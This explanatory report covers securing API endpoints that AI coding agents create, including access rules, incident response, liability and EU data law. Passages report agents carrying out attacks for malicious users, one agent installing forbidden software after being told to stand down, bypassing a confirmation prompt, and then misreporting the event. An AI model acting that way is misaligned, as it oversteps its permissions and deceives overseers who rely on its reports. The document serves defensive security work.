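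The advanced recommendations include checking permission for each field of a reply. This takes one decision for the request and another for each field, so a reply with a name, an email address and a plan needs four decisions instead of one. Chandramouli and Butcher expect only sophisticated organizations to do this, and only where the risk is highest. They think getting the decision about the whole record right is enough for most organizations.

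### One shared gateway or one per service

A company can send all its API traffic through one central gateway. This makes the rules easy to audit, and teams have nothing extra to run. But a gateway outage stops every API, one busy service can slow down the others, and changes tend to take a long time because a mistake affects everybody. An attacker inside the network can also bypass the gateway unless the services refuse calls that did not come through it.

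In the distributed arrangement, each service has its own small gateway, often running beside each copy of the service. A bad setting then affects only one team, and the gateway is much harder to bypass. However, the company runs more policy checks in total, and auditors have many more places to look. In a hybrid arrangement, a central gateway handles logins and rate limits, while each team handles authorization and checks the format of requests.

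Chandramouli and Butcher say that all three can work, but they strongly recommend the distributed arrangement to organizations that put security first. Agents complicate that advice because, if a service's gateway settings are in the same repository as its code, an agent that can edit the code can also open a new address. An agent usually can't change the settings of a central gateway. A service mesh, software that manages many small gateways from one place, can combine the two arrangements if the agent has no access to the mesh's settings. The platform should also attach a gateway to every new service automatically, because an agent that deploys a service may not add one.

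### Three requests for an account

The table follows three requests through the layers. Two come from the customer who owns account 18, through the normal web address. The third comes from a stranger who found the public address of a tunnel to an engineer's laptop, where a half-built copy of the tool is running.

| Layer | Customer 18 requests /accounts/debug | Customer 18 requests /accounts/17 | Stranger requests /accounts/17 through the tunnel |
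| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network boundary | Passes | Passes | Passes inside a connection that the laptop opened |
| Gateway | Refuses, because the address is not on the list | Passes | Not on the route |
| Service identity | Not reached | Passes, because the caller is the gateway | Probably not set up on the laptop |
| Application code | Not reached | Refuses if the code checks ownership | May not even ask for a login |
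| Database | Not reached | Returns no rows if a row rule ties accounts to owners | Depends on which database the copy uses |

The debug route is the easiest to stop, however badly the agent wrote it, as long as the allowlist has no wildcard entries.

The request for account 17 is harder to catch because the address is approved, the customer has logged in and 17 is a valid account number. An ordinary gateway has no record of who owns which account. One of the advanced recommendations is to have the gateway query an authorization system that has this record, but somebody then has to keep that system up to date as customers open and close accounts. Without such a system, the application or the database has to reject the request.

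The tunnel request bypasses the gateway's login check, rate limit and log. If the laptop copy uses the company's shared database under a restricted role, a row rule still protects account 17, because the stranger has no valid user ID. If the engineer copied real accounts into a database on the laptop, probably nothing protects them. Monitoring software on the laptop may detect the tunnel, but by then the stranger may already have the data.

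If an agent instead opened a tunnel from a server to the real account service, service identity checks would block the connection because the tunnel program does not hold the gateway's certificate.

### Restricting what agents can call

Customers increasingly reach services through AI agents, which call a set of operations designed for them instead of clicking through a website. In *The Agent in the Middle*, Yang and Hu (2026) tested whether a narrow set of operations could make up for faults in the code behind it. In October, they took 44 known vulnerabilities in 12 families of web applications and checked that each attack worked through the normal website. They then built three interfaces for agents, based only on what legitimate users need to do, and had an agent try the same attacks on behalf of a malicious user.

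| Interface | Vulnerabilities still exploitable | Legitimate workflows supported | Legitimate attempts completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One tool for each documented operation | 95% (42 of 44) | 92% (46 of 50) | 89% |
| One tool for each business task | 91% (40 of 44) | 84% (42 of 50) | 82% |
| A single tool that takes a question in plain language | 39% (17 of 44) | 46% (23 of 50) | 41% |

The plain-language interface blocked most of the attacks, but it also left out more than half of what customers legitimately do. Yang and Hu therefore compared the interfaces on the 21 workflows that all three supported, which covered 17 vulnerabilities. On these workflows, 16, 15 and 9 attacks worked, in the order of the table. The plain-language design still had an advantage, mostly because a program on the server turned each question into a few fields of fixed types and dropped the rest of the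 text, including the attack. Another company's version might keep more of the text.

The choice of agent made little difference. With the business-task interface, Claude Code, Codex and Grok Build each carried out 38 to 40 of the 44 attacks. Yang and Hu attributed none of the failures to an agent refusing. One attack, meant to get a refund without returning the goods, succeeded only because the agent did more than it was asked. The malicious user requested only the final step, but the agent first looked up the order and started the return.

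Fifteen of the 44 vulnerabilities were faults in authorization or business rules, and 14 of these could still be exploited through the business-task interface, even though a trusted program supplied the user's identity with every call and the agent could not change it. For the support tool, this would establish that the owner of account 18 is asking, but not whether that customer may read account 17. Yang and Hu conclude that the service behind the interface has to check the user's permission on every request, and that an interface can help by filling in values that depend on the user's identity. A tool called get_my_account is therefore safer than get_account, because it has no account number to change.

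The percentages do not show how common these faults are, because Yang and Hu chose the vulnerabilities and built the interfaces themselves. They also gave the agents no extra security instructions, and with such instructions the agents might have refused more often.

### Rules the agent cannot change

An agent that writes the application code may get the ownership check wrong or remove it, so the company needs a second copy of the rule somewhere the agent cannot edit. This table lists where to put that copy for each kind of access.

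| What the agent can change | Rules it can undo | Where to put the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application code | Login and ownership checks in that code | Row-level security on tables that the agent's role does not own |
| Tables it owns | Their grants and row-level security | Served tables that belong to a release role |
| Gateway settings | The list of open addresses and the rate limits | The services and the database, which check the user again |
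| Network settings on its own machine | Local blocks on tunnels | A firewall outside the machine |
| The database administrator's account | Every rule in that database | Nowhere in that database |

For most companies, the database is the best place for the ownership rule, because every version of the code has to go through it. *Compliance in Databases* (2026) explains that Postgres adds the rule's condition to a query before running it. If the agent's code queries all accounts, Postgres in effect runs "all accounts where the owner is this customer".

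This matters even more when a model writes queries at runtime, as in a chat tool that answers questions from a database. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) reports a small trial in which models received questions along with rules about which rows each role could use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rules in 2.8% of cases and DeepSeek-Coder in 50.3%. Newer models may do better, but a row rule in the database would have applied to every query from either model.

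Row-level security also has gaps. PostgreSQL's official documentation, *Row Security Policies*, states that administrators and roles with a special bypass permission are exempt, as a table's owner normally is. The owner can give up this exemption with the command FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY. But the owner can also reverse the command or switch the rules off, so the command protects against mistakes but not against an agent that owns the table.

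Policies can also cancel each other out. Postgres combines ordinary policies with "or", so a row is visible if any policy allows it. Suppose the accounts table has a policy that shows customers their own accounts, and an agent adds one that admits every logged-in user. Every customer can then read every account, although the original policy is still there. A restrictive policy, which Postgres combines with "and", prevents this:

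```sql
create policy "customers limited to their own account"
  on public.accounts as restrictive for all to authenticated
  using (auth.uid() = owner_id);
```

The combined rule is now (own account or any account) and own account, so it allows access only to the user's own account. This assumes that staff use a different database role, like support_lookup in the sample inventory entry. A release job that owns the table could still run an agent-written file that drops the restrictive policy, so the company should block any change that contains "drop policy" until a person has read it.

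Access rules in the database also depend on identifying the user. Supabase passes on the user's ID from the login token, but many applications connect to their database under one role for all customers. orestudio's *PostgreSQL Row-Level Security* shows a common solution, in which the application fills in a setting for each request and the rule compares each row with it. If the agent's code takes that value from the web address instead of the verified login, a customer can enter someone else's ID and get access to their rows. The code that fills in the setting should therefore be in a shared component that the agent cannot edit, and the agent's code should not be able to run SQL that changes the setting.

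A few operations bypass row-level security. TRUNCATE, which empties a table, ignores row rules, so the company should never grant it to a role that an endpoint uses. The checks that keep linked tables consistent also ignore row rules, so a customer who can add an invoice for any account number could find out which accounts exist by seeing which numbers return an error.

### Limiting what a faulty endpoint can expose

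Some faults will get past every rule, and the damage then depends on what the endpoint can reach. The simplest limit is on the database role. Postgres can grant access to particular columns:

```sql
grant select (id, name, email, plan)
  on public.accounts to support_lookup;
```

This keeps the fraud note out of reach as long as the role has no other access to the table.

Restricting a machine's outbound connections to a few approved addresses protects against tunnels as well as theft, because the machine cannot open a tunnel through an unapproved provider. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes such a design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. Agents doing research and development may contact only the services that provide their AI model, code storage and project tracker. The network blocks and logs all other connections.

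Lists of approved IP addresses need upkeep because large services often change their addresses. An agent can also leak data through an approved service, such as by publishing a customer list on GitHub. The proxy that makes the connection can reduce this risk by allowing access only to particular repositories.

Maiti also isolates each agent with gVisor, software that intercepts and filters a program's requests to the operating system. If somebody tricks the agent into running a harmful command, the command should not reach other programs on the same machine. Isolation does not help if the agent built the endpoint to hand out accounts.

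Credentials should also be kept out of the agent's reach. An audit of the nine agents found 12 API keys in one agent's shell settings file, including one for GitHub. In Maiti's design, the agent holds no keys and sends its requests to a small proxy beside it, which adds the key and forwards them. An attacker who takes over the agent can still use the proxy during the attack, but cannot steal the key for later use.

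A proxy that holds many programs' credentials creates a risk called the confused deputy, in which a caller tricks the proxy into using someone else's credential. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend a separate proxy for each application, and Maiti gives each agent its own. The only evidence for the design comes from Maiti, who works at the healthcare company and founded a security firm. Maiti calls the four-layer version the "target architecture", after three rounds of changes to the agents' virtual machines, so it is unclear how much of the 90-day trial tested it.

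Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. With the limit of ten requests every five minutes, a stolen token that expires after an hour exposes at most 120 accounts. A token that lasts a year could expose more than a million if nobody noticed. The credential that renews the token needs to be stored separately so that someone who steals the token can't renew it.

### How companies authenticate their agents

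Few companies seem to work this way. Postman, which sells tools for building and testing APIs, surveyed nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives for a report covered in November. A quarter of the organizations already have agents calling their APIs in production, according to *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026). About four in ten respondents have not decided how to handle credentials and identity for agents, and three in ten let agents use the same credentials as any other program. If one of those agents misbehaves, the company cannot block it without blocking other programs too.

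ITmedia's *AIエージェントが増えるのに「人間向けAPIのまま」では何が問題か 約9000人調査で見えた実態*, a Japanese article on the same survey, reports that 22.1% of respondents keep agents' credentials in environment variables or plain settings files, roughly where Maiti's audit found the 12 keys. It also reports that 44.2% have security controls for their APIs, but only 24.8% have any for agents. Postman has an interest in these findings, and respondents may not know what other teams do. The survey asked about agents that use APIs, not agents that create them, though an agent with a borrowed credential can often do both.

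Other agents work under an employee's access. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) reports data from Nudge Security, another vendor, on agents that employees build inside products such as project trackers and sales systems. A sales manager's agent can often reach everything the manager can, and its actions are logged under the manager's name. Many of these agents connect one cloud service to another, so their traffic never crosses the company's network or gateway. The permission lasts until somebody revokes it, even if the employee has stopped using the tool.

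In 2025, attackers stole permissions of this kind from Drift, an AI chat tool, and used them to take data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce systems. A company's own row rules would not have helped because the data was in Salesforce. Companies can still limit what is granted when an employee clicks "allow" and regularly check which permissions are still in use.

### What the controls cost

Strict rules break features. If a role can read only four columns, a query for every column fails with a permission error, even if the page displays only the name. A gateway that checks responses will block the new phone number field until somebody adds it to the specification. Staff who cannot look up a customer will complain, and an agent told to fix the problem may try to widen the grant, as it might after reading one of Supabase's error hints.

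The delays are usually small. *ARCADE* (Yelisetty, Sural and Nagarakatte, 2026) connected MySQL and Postgres to an outside program that decides whether to allow a query. Checks on MySQL added about 0.06 milliseconds to a query that took around 1.4 milliseconds. The slowdown was more noticeable under heavy load, and with 16 simultaneous threads the database handled 15.6% fewer queries. The system cached recent decisions and ran the deciding program on the same machine as the database, so a remote program would be slower.

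Maiti estimates that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and makes file reads 20% to 40% slower. This overhead is negligible for an agent that waits a second for its model, but it might matter for an ordinary endpoint that answers in a few milliseconds, unless the endpoint keeps its connections open.

The pressure to widen rules is probably the most serious drawback. Yelisetty and colleagues describe a hospital where a heart specialist should see only heart patients, only during a shift and only from the hospital's network. Ordinary database roles would require a separate role for each combination of department, shift and location, or 60 roles for 10 departments, 3 shifts and 2 kinds of location. In practice, they say, administrators create one role for all heart specialists and leave out the other conditions.

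Their system lets the administrator write the conditions as a single rule, but it has two limits for tables made by agents. First, it consults the outside program only after the database has refused a request, so it can add access but can't remove it, even when an existing grant is too wide. Second, a rule that covers every table in a database will also cover a table that an agent creates later, usually within a second. An administrator who writes one broad rule to save time may therefore give access to tables that nobody has designed yet.

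A company can relieve some of the pressure to switch off access rules by making narrow exceptions easy to get. If the support team needs to see phone numbers today, the person responsible for customer records should be able to add that column for that role in a few minutes, with an end date. The internal log should name the rule that blocked each request, but the caller should be told only that the request was refused. Without that log, an engineer who can't tell which rule is blocking a request is likely to switch off several.

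## Closing an endpoint and settling who is responsible

Suppose a customer reports that GET /accounts/debug returns other people's accounts to any logged-in user. The route is missing from the inventory, and nobody on the security team has heard of it.

### What to do first

The team should block the endpoint at the gateway before anyone looks for the owner or the cause. A block takes minutes and is easy to reverse, while leaving the endpoint open lets a stranger keep copying accounts.

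Blocking an endpoint is better than deleting it, because deleting the container that runs the route may also delete the record of who called it. For a Supabase table, the team should revoke the grants and keep the table. For a tunnel, it should disconnect the laptop from the network but leave it switched on, because shutting it down loses the list of running programs. Stopping only the tunnel program may not work, because settings like those on the Mac that Elastic examined can restart it.

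Next, the team copies the logs from the gateway, the application, the database and the agent's session to a place the agent cannot write to. Logs expire, and the team's own test requests will soon be mixed in with the stranger's.

The team then revokes every credential the endpoint used or could have returned, including any keys in tables it could read, because closing the route does not revoke them.

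The same session may have made other endpoints, and a quick search can easily miss some. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a university lab where an agent installed software it had been told to leave alone. About 18 hours later, a second agent found one unauthorized package and removed it. That review had checked packages but not the file system or the registry. Days afterwards, a fuller review found 107 unauthorized folders and an overwritten registry that no longer listed the first agent's 17 original skills. For the support tool, the team should compare every route, grant, saved tool and scheduled job with a copy from before the session.

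Working out which data outsiders read takes longest, so it comes after the steps that stop further loss. Notifying the authorities and the people affected comes last because the notice has to include facts, but the legal time limit may already have started.

The agent's own account of events is weak evidence. In the lab, the agent first reported a technical failure caused by a missing dependency, then described breaking a rule when the researchers used structured questioning. Because the same model gave both accounts of the same event, Cuadros and Maiga relied mainly on the system logs.

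### Stopping the agent from making it again

Deleting the debug route does not remove whatever led the agent to write it, which may be a saved tool, a template, or a line in the agent's instructions such as "add a debug route to every service". The team should find and correct the cause, then give the agent the original task again in a test copy.

One clean run is weak evidence that the agent won't write the route again. If it writes the route one time in four, three runs in a row will come out clean 42% of the time, and ten runs about 6% of the time. The build check and the gateway's list therefore still need to refuse the route.

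Telling the agent not to do it again is not enough either. Six hours before the lab incident, the second agent had told the first to "stand down" on installing the tool, and the first had acknowledged the message. The lead researcher then forwarded a social media thread about the tool for discussion and said "continué", meaning "keep talking". The first agent treated this as approval. Within 12 minutes it had skipped a confirmation prompt by adding `--yes`, installed a package system-wide and tried an administrator command. The command failed because the agent lacked permissions, and the researcher stopped the agent.

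This is a single case, and Cuadros built and ran the system. The agent also had unusually free access and conflicting instructions, including one to be resourceful before asking. But the refusal existed only as a message, which the agent could weigh against other messages. A rule that the agent lacked the credentials to change would not have that weakness.

Blocking one endpoint can also leave the same fault open at another. By the time Palmer found Linkable open again, the site had moved to a different endpoint. Palmer does not say whether a person or an AI made the move. The team should test every endpoint that reaches customer records to confirm that outsiders cannot read them.

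### A timeline for the support tool

Here is how the response might go, with invented times.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Monday 2 November, 09:10 | A release puts GET /accounts/debug online |
| Tuesday 17 November, 14:00 | A customer reports it |
| 14:40 | An engineer confirms the fault with invented accounts |
| 15:00 | The gateway blocks the address |
| 15:20 | The team copies the logs |
| 16:00 | The team cancels the route's database password and an email service key |
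| 18:00 | A search of the session's work finds GET /accounts/export, and the gateway blocks that too |
| Wednesday 18 November, 10:40 | Release records lead to the engineer who ran the session, and the head of customer records takes charge |
| Friday 20 November, 10:00 | The company notifies the data protection authority |
| 16:00 | A release without either route passes its tests, and the team has corrected the instruction that produced them |

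Exposure time runs from when outsiders could first reach the endpoint until they no longer could. For the debug route, it was 15 days, 5 hours and 50 minutes. The time to find an owner, counted from the customer's report, was 20 hours and 40 minutes. The time to closure, counted from the report until the endpoint was gone and the team had dealt with what produced it, was 3 days and 2 hours.

The team blocked the route one hour after the report, rather than the nearly 21 hours it would have taken if they had waited for an owner. A faster response could have shortened the 15-day exposure by at most an hour, while a daily comparison of live routes with the inventory could have cut it to about one day.

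According to Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026), a change to the company's own servers on 3 February let any logged-in user with a public project's link read its source code and chat history. Lovable had deliberately closed that access the year before. It fixed the fault on 20 April, within two hours of a researcher's public post.

But another researcher had reported it privately on 22 February. Of the 76 days of exposure, 19 came before that report and 57 after it. The outside firm that screened reports for Lovable had closed this one and several others because Lovable's documentation still described the access as intended. The time to fix was two hours from the public post but eight weeks from the first report. A company should measure the time to fix from the first report, even if somebody wrongly dismissed it.

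### When logs are missing

Suppose the company has 50,000 accounts and its gateway keeps logs for seven days. The copy of the logs made at 15:20 on 17 November goes back to 15:20 on 10 November, so just over eight of the 15 days are missing. The surviving logs contain 31 requests from the engineer's laptop and 12 from the customer who reported the fault. The company can confirm that an outsider read up to 12 accounts, but it can't rule out that somebody copied all 50,000 in the first week. Scaling up the 12 to estimate the total would be a mistake, because someone could have copied every account in one night.

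Rate limits and database statistics can also narrow the range. If the gateway limited each login to ten requests every five minutes, one login could have read at most about 23,800 accounts in the missing period. Postgres does not record individual reads by default, but it keeps running totals of the rows read from each table. If the company saves those totals every night, a jump of 50,000 would suggest that someone copied the table, though it would not identify the caller.

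Some logs omit details needed to tell who called an endpoint or whose data they read. Many web servers and gateways can drop the part of an address after the question mark from their logs. The entry for a request to /accounts/debug?id=17 then shows that somebody called the route but not whose account they read. A log without user IDs may not distinguish the engineer from a stranger on the same office network.

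If the agent's session log is missing, the team may not know when the endpoint opened, what else the session created or which credentials it used. The team can only give a range for the exposure time, and it should revoke every credential the agent could have accessed.

Good logs do not give an instant answer either. Two days after its fix, Lovable was still reviewing which projects other users had viewed.

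### Who should answer for the fault

The clearest dispute over who is responsible for AI-built endpoints concerns the missing access rules that Palmer found in Lovable apps. Palmer emailed Lovable on 21 March 2025. Lovable confirmed receipt three days later but, according to Palmer, never sent a proper reply. On 14 April Palmer sent a formal notice with a 45-day deadline, and on 29 May published the flaw, saying Lovable had neither meaningfully fixed it nor told its users.

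The NVD record for the vulnerability has two labels that support different answers about who is responsible. One is "Disputed", because Lovable says each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data. The other is "Exclusively Hosted Service", which means the affected software exists only in a service the supplier runs, so customers cannot install a patch.

Lovable's best argument is that only the customer knows who should see which data. An open table could hold a restaurant's menu or a list of patients, and a platform that closed every table would break apps whose owners want their tables public. The customer also decides to collect the data, controls the database and can change its rules.

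That argument applies to choosing who gets access, but it does not justify leaving access open by default. A platform can start every table closed and ask the customer, in plain words, who may read it. The problem was not limited to beginners, since a Lovable employee maintained Linkable when Palmer found it open for the second time. Lovable conceded part of this in 2025. *Lovable Vulnerability Explained* (2025), by its competitor Superblocks, quotes a public statement in which Lovable said "we're not yet where we want to be in terms of security".

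Customers can reply that accepting responsibility means little if they don't understand what they have accepted. A shop owner who asks for a booking site gets a working page and has no reason to suspect that strangers can query the database behind it. Lovable's account of the 2026 incident supports this, since the company reports that many users thought a "public" project meant that their finished app was visible on the web, not that others could read how they had built it. If Palmer is right that Lovable did not warn users in 2025, customers could not have fixed a fault they had not heard of.

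The people whose details leaked had given them to the shop, not to Lovable, and they can't negotiate with a platform they may never have heard of. The shop therefore has to answer to them first, and can take up its own complaint with Lovable afterwards.

The company that made the underlying AI model has the most distant role. It usually doesn't hold the app's data or choose its database, and it doesn't decide when to publish. The platform writes the model's instructions and chooses the tests, so it can prevent many of these faults. A model often writes safer code when its instructions name the weaknesses to avoid, as the benchmark scores for Claude Opus 4.5 show.

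This defense weakens when the model's maker also supplies the agent. Anthropic makes both the model in Claude Code and the software that lets it run commands, so it has some of the control a platform has over what the agent may publish. A model maker can also test a new release across thousands of tasks, so it is well placed to notice if the release often writes policies that admit every logged-in user.

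The fairest division is probably to hold each party responsible for the part it can fix most easily. The platform can change one default for all its customers, a customer can specify who its staff are, and a model maker can measure a recurring fault and publish the results. The platform is still responsible once it knows about a leak, because it may be the only party able to identify everyone affected.

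### Legal duties

Three sets of rules are likely to apply to an exposed endpoint. None of them exempts code because an AI wrote it.

| Rules | Who has to act | When | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | The organization that decides why and how to use the personal data (the controller) | After a personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours |
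| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The company that markets the product under its name (the manufacturer) | After malicious exploitation or a severe incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details, then a final report |
| PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard | Businesses that handle card data | All the time | The inventory has to stay current |

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) counts unauthorized access to personal data as a breach, whether a person or an AI system exposed the data. Article 33, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, requires the controller to notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible. In the timeline, the engineer confirmed the fault at 14:40 on Tuesday, so the company should assume that the deadline is no later than 14:40 on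 Friday.

The notice must give the approximate number of people affected "where possible", according to Advisera's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*. The company can therefore report 12 accounts as confirmed, explain that up to 50,000 are uncertain and send more details later. Missing logs do not remove the duty to notify, and they make it harder to argue that a risk is unlikely. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected, according to the legal guide *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*. Even when it decides not to notify, it must keep a record of the breach.

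A company that handles data on the controller's behalf, called a processor, must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. A platform that hosts a customer's database will often be a processor. It is less clear whether Lovable was a processor in 2025, because the data was usually stored in the customer's own Supabase project.

The EU may loosen these rules. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 21 October the Council, which represents EU governments, backed limiting notification to high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* says negotiations will start only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Until a new law takes effect, the 72-hour deadline still applies.

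For products sold in the EU, most of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, but its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and also cover products already on the market. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the reporting portal, which opened the same day. The portal has no API yet, so someone has to fill in a web form. A company should register and find out which national team receives its reports before it has anything to report.

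The Act defines a manufacturer as whoever develops a product, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name, even free of charge. A company that sells an app written entirely by an agent fits that definition. The Act does not cover the staff-only support tool because the company does not supply it to anyone. But if customers use a mobile app that depends on the account service, the service counts as part of that product. The Act does not cover ordinary websites that do not support a product, which probably excludes many Lovable apps.

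A vulnerability report is due only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. The customer who reported the debug route probably would not count, but an unknown caller who copied 4,000 accounts might. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* says that, under the European Commission's guidance, the reporting period starts once the company is reasonably certain after a prompt initial assessment. A company without logs may never find evidence of exploitation and so never have to file this report. It still has to consider the separate duty to report severe incidents, which include incidents merely capable of harming the confidentiality of sensitive data.

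The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and the final report on a severe incident is due within a month of the 72-hour notification. The company must also inform affected users. Small firms face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they must still report.

From December 2027, new products will also need a secure default configuration and limited external interfaces. Older products must meet those requirements only after a substantial modification, which includes a change that affects their compliance. An agent could arguably make such a modification by adding an open endpoint to an older product.

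PCI DSS is a payment card security standard that card companies enforce through contracts, not a law. Requirement 6.3.2 of version 4.0.1, published in 2024, became mandatory on 31 March 2025. It calls for an inventory of bespoke and custom software and the third-party components inside it. The inventory covers software that an agent writes for a company, as it does software written by employees.

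The inventory covers software, though, not endpoints. A company could list its account service correctly and still not know about /accounts/debug, and a database table exposed as an API without new code might not be listed at all. The standard's rule on manual code review does refer to the code's author, and requires someone else to do the review. When an agent wrote the code, the safest reading is that the person who prompted it counts as the author and a colleague should review it.
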